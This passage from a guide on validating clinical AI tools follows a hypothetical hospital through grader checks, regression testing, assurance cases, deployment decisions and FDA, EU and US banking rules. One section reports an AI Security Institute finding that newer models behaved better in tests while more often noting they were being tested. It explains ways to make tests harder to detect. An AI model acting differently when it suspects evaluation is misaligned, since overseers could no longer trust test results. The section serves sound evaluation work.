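| Model | Average single try | Right at least twice | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 86% | 81% |
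| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 40% | 19% |

Most of Opus 5.5's errors fell on the same 20 questions, which it never got right. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have been right all three times on only 70% of the questions. Because the errors repeated, asking three times and taking the majority answer would have raised its score by about one point. Consistency tests detect answers that change between runs, so they miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

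A single run can also hide differences between models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first-run scores overlapped. But Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in each of three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

Rewording the input is a harder test than repeating it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives the example of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that solved an algebra problem in its original wording but solved only two of seven rewordings with the same meaning. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave small open models the same 2,365 questions in 32 formats, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Two of the models each averaged 61%, but one's score varied by 26 points across formats and the other's by only 8. Leading models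 are much larger and probably steadier, but B can't assume that its vendor's prompt is typical.

For the summaries, B could prepare three versions of each case, with the notes in a different order or with abbreviations spelled out, and run each version three times. A case would pass only if all nine summaries contained the required facts and no dangerous mistakes. This would produce 2,700 summaries, which would take a clinician 180 hours to read at four minutes each.

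### Checking the automated grader

The usual way to save this time is to have another language model grade the summaries, but the grader also makes mistakes. Bordes and colleagues note that models trained to evaluate others inherit biases from their own training data. Simpler automatic scoring can also fail, by rejecting good answers that aren't in the answer key. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, researchers reread answers first marked wrong and found three correct alternatives from each of two GPT-5.6 models.

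People therefore have to grade some of the same summaries and compare their grades with the grading model's. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, suggests having people label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model label the rest. It also describes an earlier proposal to have engineers and radiologists audit the grader, with an acceptance rate above 95%.

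A figure like that can be misleading when mistakes are rare. Suppose B's clinicians grade 1,000 summaries and find dangerous mistakes in 60:

| | Clinicians: dangerous | Clinicians: acceptable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: dangerous | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Grader: acceptable | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| All | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The grader's verdicts match the clinicians' on 950 summaries, or 95%, but it misses half of the dangerous ones. A grader that passed every summary would have matched on 94%. Cohen's kappa, which was used to correct the agreement between A's doctors for chance, is only 0.52. The grader's estimate that 5% of summaries are dangerous is still close to the clinicians' 6%, because the safe summaries it wrongly flags partly offset the dangerous ones it misses. B could use the grader, with caution, to compare versions of the tool, but not to decide which summaries are safe.

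B can measure how many mistakes the grader misses by planting some, which avoids reading thousands of summaries. A clinician takes 100 good summaries and puts one dangerous mistake into each, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test probably overstates slightly how many mistakes the grader catches. B should also use a grader from a different developer, since a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

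### When the developer changes the model

B should ask the vendor for a fixed version of the model, and for notice before the vendor moves to another. After any change to the model, prompts or filters, B should rerun the old tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Engineers call this regression testing.

Newer versions are not reliably better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* found that accuracy across its models did not follow their release dates. It also reran two comparisons between older and newer versions about a day later, and only one of the gaps held up. On the solvable problems, Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 29 to 25 the first time and 28 to 24 the second. That lead could be due to chance, because in the second round the two models differed on only eight problems, six in favour of the newer one. If the versions were equally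 good, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time.

B should look at the individual cases as well as the total. Suppose the old version passes 270 of 300 cases and the new one passes 272. The new version may have fixed 18 cases and broken 16. If it leaves out an allergy in three of the broken cases, B has good reason to refuse the update despite the higher score.

Using a fixed version only postpones the problem, because developers eventually withdraw old models. The developer might also change something without telling anyone. Innolitics suggests rerunning a test every night to catch this. If B reran 50 cases that normally always pass, and a change had broken 5% of cases like them, there would be a 92% chance of at least one failure on the first night. If the change had broken only 1%, the chance would be 40%. If the developer cuts off access altogether, B needs a fallback,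 which here is to page the nurse without a summary.

### When a model recognises a test

All of these tests assume that the model will behave the same way in use. It may behave differently if something in the input reveals that it is being tested. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that when it replayed a test, newer models behaved better but also said more often that they were being tested. A better result in such a test could mean that the model has improved, that it has recognised the test, or both.

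B can make its tests harder to detect by using real records instead of tidy invented ones, and by sending them through the same software as live cases. A silent trial already does both. B can also search the model's output for remarks about being tested, though a model might detect a test without its output showing it. The only full check is to keep reviewing a sample of outputs after launch. Test detection matters less for a tool that writes five lines for a nurse than for an agent that can order medical tests or change records. Such an agent is also subject to the additional failure modes in Microsoft's list.

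### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance and is not binding. According to its web page, it proposes no policy changes and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. It is still the most detailed sign of how FDA might treat a tool like B's. American bank regulators, by contrast, left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance.

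The paper rates the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the paper's examples:

| How independently it acts | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | Calculates a risk of heart disease |
| Directs someone to act | Urges a patient to seek emergency care |
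| Acts under a clinician's supervision | None given |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection |

Starting stroke treatment without supervision would rank higher than prescribing the antibiotics, because a mistake could do far more harm. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not lower its rating. Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as a harm, as does failing to send someone who needs to go. Under this scheme, B's summary would count as giving information as long as it described what had changed. If it included "call the doctor now", it would count as directing action, even though the output would still be only text.

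The agency is also considering what it calls a competency-based approach, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency is doing so because these devices can have so many different inputs and outputs that testing a representative sample may be impractical. The manufacturer would first test the device outside the clinic on up to ten kinds of skill and behaviour, including recognising emergencies, staying within its intended scope, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could range from a test on past patient records or a silent trial to a randomised trial. Both stages would assess the finished device, not the language model alone.

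Validating a single-purpose classifier is more direct than testing competency. B can count how many of 246 deteriorations the alert catches and use the result to estimate how many it will catch among similar patients next year. A competency test samples skills, and the assessor has to infer that they carry over to situations nobody tested. This inference is fairly safe for human doctors, because someone who can manage a difficult case can nearly always manage an easy one. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest it is less safe for language models, which can do very difficult work and still fail on questions people find easy. Language models' outputs also often have no single right answer to count. For these, the paper suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician.

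The paper addresses two of B's other problems. Developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily give the agency confidential files on their training data and known failures, which device makers could cite in their applications. B would not see these files, and the paper acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose. The paper also raises the question of how device makers should detect and respond to changes in someone else's model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as the possibilities under discussion.

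### Responses to the paper

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risk. It also prefers testing specific tasks to judging general "competency", which seems right for B, since the hospital needs accurate summaries, not a model that could pass a medical exam. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospital and doctor groups want the companies that make these tools to be responsible for their safety and performance. They argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate the tools.

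The most contested question may be whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. But monitoring finds harm only after it has reached patients, and it can be slow. If one summary in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake and B's clinicians reviewed 100 a month, they would find one about every ten months. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has said it might accept such a trade but has been reluctant to do so.

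Lawyers also disagree about how much the agency could do under existing law. Lenz says the proposals for testing before launch appear to fit existing processes, but the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly require new legislation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the agency's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance. Covington expects that this could take months or years.

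Lenz mainly criticizes the paper for discussing pass marks without explaining how a manufacturer should work out what the device must do. This is the hardest part for an open-ended tool, and B can make it easier by giving the language model less to do. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the agency cleared in December 2025, as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. B could similarly have ordinary software copy the patient's allergies and current drugs into the message, and have the language model describe only what has changed. The copied lines would then have one right answer for each patient, and B could treat any wrong line as a bug.

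## Assembling the evidence and deciding whether to deploy

Hospital B's validation team now has documents about the invented alert, including the statement of intended use, A's provenance record, test results and a list of failure modes. All of them could be accurate and still not justify using the alert. An assurance case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written such cases, usually called safety cases, for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

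### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts from a claim, such as "the alert will catch at least 75% of the patients who deteriorate on hospital B's general wards". The evidence might be hospital A's test, in which the alert caught 400 of the 500 patients who deteriorated. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument is that B would run the same model on similar patients, which assumes, for example, that B's nurses record observations as often as A's.

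A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim despite the evidence. Hospital A may have mislabelled some of the 500 patients, which would make the 80% wrong, so hospital B could check a sample of the labels. The 80% may be right for A but not hold at B if B's nurses chart every eight hours instead of every four, because the model would then have older readings. B could test for this by rerunning A's test with every second observation deleted. B's own past records might also show that the alert catches only 70%, in which case B has to give up the claim.

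Writing the argument down exposes steps that people had taken for granted. A's test report doesn't show how often B's nurses chart, and nobody would have a reason to find out until the assumption was written down with someone named as responsible for it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method developed at the University of York for building a safety case around a machine learning component. It has six stages, each of which produces both evidence and a piece of the argument:

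| Stage | What the team does | For the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet | The alert finds patients; nurses and regular rounds do the rest |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable demands on the model | Minimum sensitivity, maximum visits a day |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data for development and testing | A's records and their provenance |
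| 4. Learning | Builds the model, tests it and records the choices made | A's development work |
| 5. Verification | Tests the finished model against the stage 2 requirements | B's past records, behavioural tests |
| 6. Deployment | Connects the model to the rest of the system and tests them together | Silent trial, simulations with nurses |

The second stage takes more work than it seems to. In the guidance's driving example, the car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. Developers can't train a detector on that sentence, so they translate it into a limit on the size of the boxes that the detector draws around pedestrians. Each box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

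Hawkins and colleagues also want the team to account for other protections. The model may not have to be as good if another component or a person would catch its errors, but the team has to allow for the person's automation bias. B's regular rounds are one such protection. If a manager later cut the rounds, the case would no longer hold, even with the same model.

The method covers only the machine learning component. It explicitly assumes that the component's requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to demonstrate. A developer could therefore complete all six stages for a model that predicts the wrong target. The method also concentrates on models trained once on labelled data, so it suits the alert better than the language model that writes summaries. It is written mainly for developers, but B bought its model. B will have little first-hand evidence for stages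 3 and 4 and will have to rely more on stages 5 and 6.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator under deliberately narrow conditions. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence. A hospital that tried to produce all 34 for every tool would probably stop reading them, so hospital tools need a shorter safety case.

### A case for hospital B

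B's main claim might be that the alert, with its scores corrected for B's patients, is acceptable for nurses in charge of adult general wards as long as regular rounds continue. Before the silent trial, the case beneath that claim could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence so far | What would defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target picks out patients who would benefit from earlier attention | Clinicians' review of a sample of stays | A's nurses rescued many surgical patients, so the labels leave them out | Partly supported |
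| B may use the model | A's provenance record | A's approval covers only care at A | Open |
| The alert is accurate enough at B | A's results, adjusted for B's lower rate of deterioration | The silent trial misses a pass mark | Open |
| Nurses respond well to it | Simulation with 30 nurses | Nurses check unflagged patients less often | Partly supported |
| Failures do limited harm | Failure analysis; rehearsed return to the old procedure | B has cut its rounds | Supported |
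| The benefit is worth the interruptions | Net benefit, with a miss nine times as bad as a false alert | Staff put the ratio much lower | Disputed |

The medical director can use a table like this to decide the order of work. The permission question could end the project and takes one letter to answer, so B should settle it before starting a six-month trial.

### Two criticisms of assurance cases

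In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people responsible for it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades of flying and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

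Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that this problem comes from the form itself. Because of confirmation bias, engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. She recommends that they look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who run the equipment write as much of them as possible. He suggested calling them "risk cases". B can go further by asking two members of the validation team to write the strongest case against release, and having the medical director read it alongside the case for release. This is worth the few days it takes, though it won't expose an assumption that both sets of writers share.

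The other criticism is that an assurance case ends with the word "acceptable" and doesn't measure how confident anyone should be. Suppose the main claim needs five supporting claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, though the reviewer would have to invent that figure. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the doubts all come from one source, such as a single faulty extract of B's records, the chance could be as high as 95%. At worst, if no two of the claims could fail together, it is 75%.

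Researchers have proposed many ways to do such calculations. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that they could produce implausible results. They advised against relying on such techniques for critical systems until someone had validated them. For B, a short list of the remaining doubts, with the harm that would result if each proved right, is more useful than a percentage. Where the evidence is statistical, as it is for sensitivity, the case should still include the interval.

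### What regulators require in December 2026

A regulator's approval would not settle whether the alert is good enough for B. But the rules affect which evidence B can expect to receive and which it must bargain for. They differ widely in force:

| Rules | Who has to act | Duty | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks, govern data, document, log, inform, allow oversight, be accurate | Binding | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
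| SR 26-2, for US banks | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Validate and monitor models | Not enforceable | April 2026 |
| HTI-5, for US health record software | Developers of certified software | Removes duties to disclose and manage risks | Binding, but it repeals | 28 December 2026 |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Makers of AI devices | Describe and justify future changes | Recommendation | Final, August 2025 |
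| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Makers of AI devices | Document the device across its life | Draft | January 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

The European duties most closely match the tasks B has been working through. Article 9 requires a risk management process, including tests against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Article 10 requires data that suit the setting where the system will be used. Articles 11 and 12 cover technical documentation and automatic logs. Article 13 requires providers to tell the organisations that use a system what it can and can't do. Article 14 requires that people can oversee and override the system, and that they know about automation bias. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles requires evidence that patients do better with the system than without it.

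The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The deadline for systems in the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that also fall under older product laws, such as those for medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A deterioration alert would usually be in the second group.

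Orrick describes technical standards as a major difficulty that contributed to the delay. Standards matter because a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" does not specify what a manufacturer must measure, and following a recognised standard is one way to demonstrate compliance. The amended Act requires the European Commission to request unified standards covering both the AI Act and the product laws. Vendors that wait for these standards before setting their own pass marks could face a long delay.

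The new dates could also discourage maintenance. A system for one of the listed high-risk uses that is already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor might therefore sell early and leave the model alone while its calibration drifts. The Act's definition of substantial modification limits this problem because it excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment, which can include routine recalibration.

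Developers often need sensitive personal data to check whether a system fails one ethnic group more than another. One amendment to the Act may help by giving more of them a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, though it does not require anyone to do so. The use must be strictly necessary, and developers must first have considered other data.

### Guidance for American banks

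SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance, though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance recommends the most rigorous work on models that affect large sums or serve important purposes. A bank may only have to list an immaterial model and monitor whether it becomes important.

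The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so banks have to work out their own controls for them. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Validation should normally come before first use, but the guidance accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model sooner if the bank gives more attention to the model's limits, tells the people affected by them, and adds controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. This is sensible for a model that estimates losses on a new type of loan, since the bank can cap the loans. A hospital should be more cautious about using a model early. In a severe flu season, B might be tempted to switch on the alert halfway through its silent trial, but nurses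 would then have little time to answer false alerts or notice what the alert had missed.

### What American health software no longer has to disclose

Since January 2025, certified health record software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. They include who developed and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how it was validated, and its known risks. Developers have also had to manage the risks of these tools. If B bought the alert as part of such software, the attributes would provide much of the alert's provenance record.

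*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026. It was issued by ONC, the federal health IT office that was recently called ASTP. The rule removes the source attributes and the risk management requirements, according to the National Law Review. Developers may still have duties under their contracts, FDA rules and laws against discrimination.

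Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the agency's reasons. The agency said that clinicians rarely opened the information while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When it proposed the change, it had also argued that the expected savings had not appeared and that other technology companies working in health care had no such duty.

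The California Department of Justice (2026) objected to the proposal, citing its own inquiry into hospitals. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and that they generally could not see how vendors had built the tools. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. Those responses came from the coalition's own members, and the ratings don't show whether respondents use the information. The American Hospital Association also wanted to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

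The agency is probably right about clinicians at the bedside, since a nurse answering a page has no time to read about training data. But some commenters replied that the main readers were the committees that buy and approve these tools, and evidence about clinicians is not relevant to that objection. B's validation team would have used nearly every item.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, so the change mostly moves the work to them. A large hospital can insist on 31 answers, but a small one may have to take what the vendor offers. Prices are unlikely to fall. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the agency expects developers to put their savings into new technology instead. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking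 Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the agency might return to the subject in its next rule, but it is unclear whether it would bring back any disclosure.

### The FDA and changes agreed in advance

Much of the decision support in health records falls outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Under the agency's final guidance of January 2026, whether software counts as a device depends partly on whether a health professional can independently evaluate its output, as Mondaq explains. B should ask the vendor to state in writing whether the alert is a device and, if so, what the FDA cleared it for.

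For tools that are devices, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should document and submit, and its appendices include an example model card. The document is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months, along with drafting guidance on generative AI.

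A manufacturer that significantly alters a cleared device ordinarily has to apply again, which discourages it from retraining a model even when retraining would help. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets the manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan has to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

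A hypothetical plan for the alert might allow the vendor to refit the model every year on recent admissions, using the same inputs. The new version would have to catch at least as many deteriorations as the old one in a fixed set of 10,000 admissions, without raising more false alerts. The vendor would also have to give hospitals 60 days' notice. The plan would not cover adding nurses' notes as an input or scoring children. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

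Such plans make useful updates easier, but B could then receive a model that has changed since the original application without any regulator looking at it again. The vendor's fixed test set may also contain nobody from B. The contract should therefore let B keep the old version until it has run its own tests.

### Who signs, and what stops a release

None of these rules tells a hospital who should approve an alert. The bank guidance comes closest, with its advice to name the individuals responsible for key activities from development to monitoring. B could ask five people to sign separate statements:

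| Person | What they confirm |
|---|---|
| Head of the validation team | The team ran the planned tests, and the case contains every result |
| Senior doctor for the general wards | The ratio of harms, the exclusions and the remaining risks are acceptable |
| Head of nursing | The wards can answer the alerts, and regular rounds will continue |
| Head of IT | The data feed, the off switch and the return to the old procedure all work |
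| Medical director | The alert may run on named wards, under stated conditions, until a stated date |

The vendor supplies evidence but doesn't sign anything. The head of validation can stop a release, but only the medical director can approve one. Approval rests with one person because when a whole committee approves a system, each member can later say that the others were satisfied.

Some results should stop a release whatever else the case contains:

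- The alert missed a pass mark that B had fixed beforehand.
- A planned test has no result.
- A failure with a severity of 9 or 10 has no response.
- B does not have the right to use the model or its data.
- The wards could not cope if the alert stopped working.

B can handle other problems by attaching conditions to the approval. If there is too little evidence that the alert works for dialysis patients, B can exclude them. If the night shift has too few nurses to answer pages, B can limit the alert to daytime. B should also set an expiry date, after which the software switches itself off unless the medical director renews the approval. Otherwise a trial on two wards can become permanent because nobody schedules a meeting to review it.

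Another condition should be a record of how often staff disagree with the system. In a six-state Medicare pilot, for example, software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians withdrew no approvals, they approved 58% of the requests the software had not (22 of every 38). A hospital that found nurses overruling its alert that often would want to know why, although the rate alone does not show who was right in each case.

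### When to withdraw the alert

B should decide before launch what would make it switch the alert off, for the same reason it sets pass marks before a test. Some triggers need no statistics, such as pages going to the wrong ward or the software scoring a patient using another patient's record. If either happens, the shift leader should turn the alert off at once.

A gradual decline is harder to judge. Suppose B releases a version that catches 55% of deteriorating patients. If about 40 patients a month across the hospital would deteriorate without intervention, the alert would catch 22 and miss 18. If nurses act on the 22 alerts and prevent ten of the deteriorations, the records will show only 30 deteriorations, 12 of them with alerts. Measured sensitivity falls to 40% because the records leave out the deteriorations that the alert helped prevent. A rule that withdrew the alert when measured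 sensitivity fell below 50% would therefore remove an alert that was working.

The number of missed patients does not have this flaw, since nurses can't respond to an alert that never came. If the average is 18 misses a month, chance alone would produce a month with 26 or more about once in two years, and one with 30 or more about once in 14 years. B could investigate at 26 and suspend the alert at 30. During a release on two small wards, there would be too few misses for such rules, so someone should review every missed patient instead.

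Suspending the alert must be easy. If the shift leader needs a manager's permission at three in the morning, the alert will usually stay on.

### Which changes need new tests

Repeating every test after every change would stop B from making any, so the tests should match what the change could affect:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Recalculate sensitivity, net benefit and daily visits from stored scores |
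| Scores recalibrated, same model | The above, and calibration on recent admissions |
| Model retrained or given new inputs | Behavioural tests, past records, then a short silent run |
| New laboratory equipment or record software | Range checks, comparison of inputs, then a short silent run |
| Pages go to doctors instead of nurses | Simulation and a limited release |
| New group of patients, such as children | A new statement of intended use, then everything |
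| No known change for a year | Calibration and net benefit on recent admissions |

The vendor makes only some of these changes. B's own laboratory can change the alert's inputs without anyone there knowing the alert exists, as happened in Toronto when a new blood test reported its results on a different scale. B therefore needs a list of which departments supply data to which systems, and a rule that those departments give notice of changes.

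A new use needs the same care even if the software has not changed. The Federal Reserve's guidance says that extending a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty and may call for further analysis. If managers began using the alert's scores to decide how many nurses each ward gets, B would be using a system untested for that purpose.

### The decision for hospital B

With the law and the procedure settled, B can decide about the alert. These are the expected results per 10,000 admissions at B, all invented, for A's original threshold, the threshold corrected for B's lower rate of deterioration, and one in between:

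| Threshold on A's scores | Sensitivity | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (original) | 80% | 160 | 1,470 | −0.0003 |
| 0.12 | 76% | 152 | 1,303 | 0.0007 |
| 0.22 (corrected) | 55% | 110 | 588 | 0.0045 |

B rejects the original threshold because its net benefit is negative, and the corrected threshold because its sensitivity is below the required 75%. Only a threshold of 0.12 should meet both requirements, and only narrowly, so B fixes the threshold at that value for the silent trial.

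After 12,300 admissions, the alert has caught 181 of the 246 patients who deteriorated, or 74%, but it needed to catch 185. It has also fired for 1,640 stable patients, so its net benefit is (181 − 1,640/9)/12,300, or −0.0001. The project manager points out that the alert was four patients short and that its true sensitivity could easily be 76%, which is within the 95% interval of 68% to 79%. But the alert missed both targets, and with a net benefit of about zero, B loses very little by rejecting it, so the medical director refuses release.

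The trial also stored every hidden score, so the team can calculate that the corrected threshold would have caught 135 patients and sent 720 false alerts, for a net benefit of 0.0045. This suggests that the 75% requirement was a mistake, because it excluded a system that would probably improve on current care. Even if nurses became less watchful, as in the earlier example, 67.5% of deteriorating patients would get help in time (0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.40), compared with 60% without alerts.

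Fixed pass marks are meant to prevent people from changing a requirement after a failed test, so B has to make the change openly. The clinical leaders, not the project team, make the change and write down why. They drop the minimum sensitivity and instead require the whole 95% interval for net benefit to lie above zero. B has to test the new pass mark on new patients, because the leaders chose it after seeing the results from the old ones. If the true net benefit is 0.0045, a test on about 4,600 admissions has an 80% chance of passing, and B needs a little over two months to collect that many.

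In this second silent trial, the alert catches 50 of 92 deteriorating patients and sends 275 false alerts. The net benefit is 0.0042, with an interval from 0.0011 to 0.0073, and the alert passes. It would send about five pages a day across the hospital, well under the limit of 20 visits.

The medical director approves the alert for two wards for six months. Regular rounds continue, B controls the threshold, and every nurse learns in training that the alert misses nearly half of the patients who deteriorate. B will extend it to other wards only if nurses examine the patient within 30 minutes of at least 90% of alerts. The head of nursing signs with a written reservation. There are more than five false alerts for each true one, and the ward staff had said a miss was only four times as bad as a false alert. By their own figures they would be better off without the alert, so they have to be asked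 at the six-month review whether they still weigh misses and false alerts that way.
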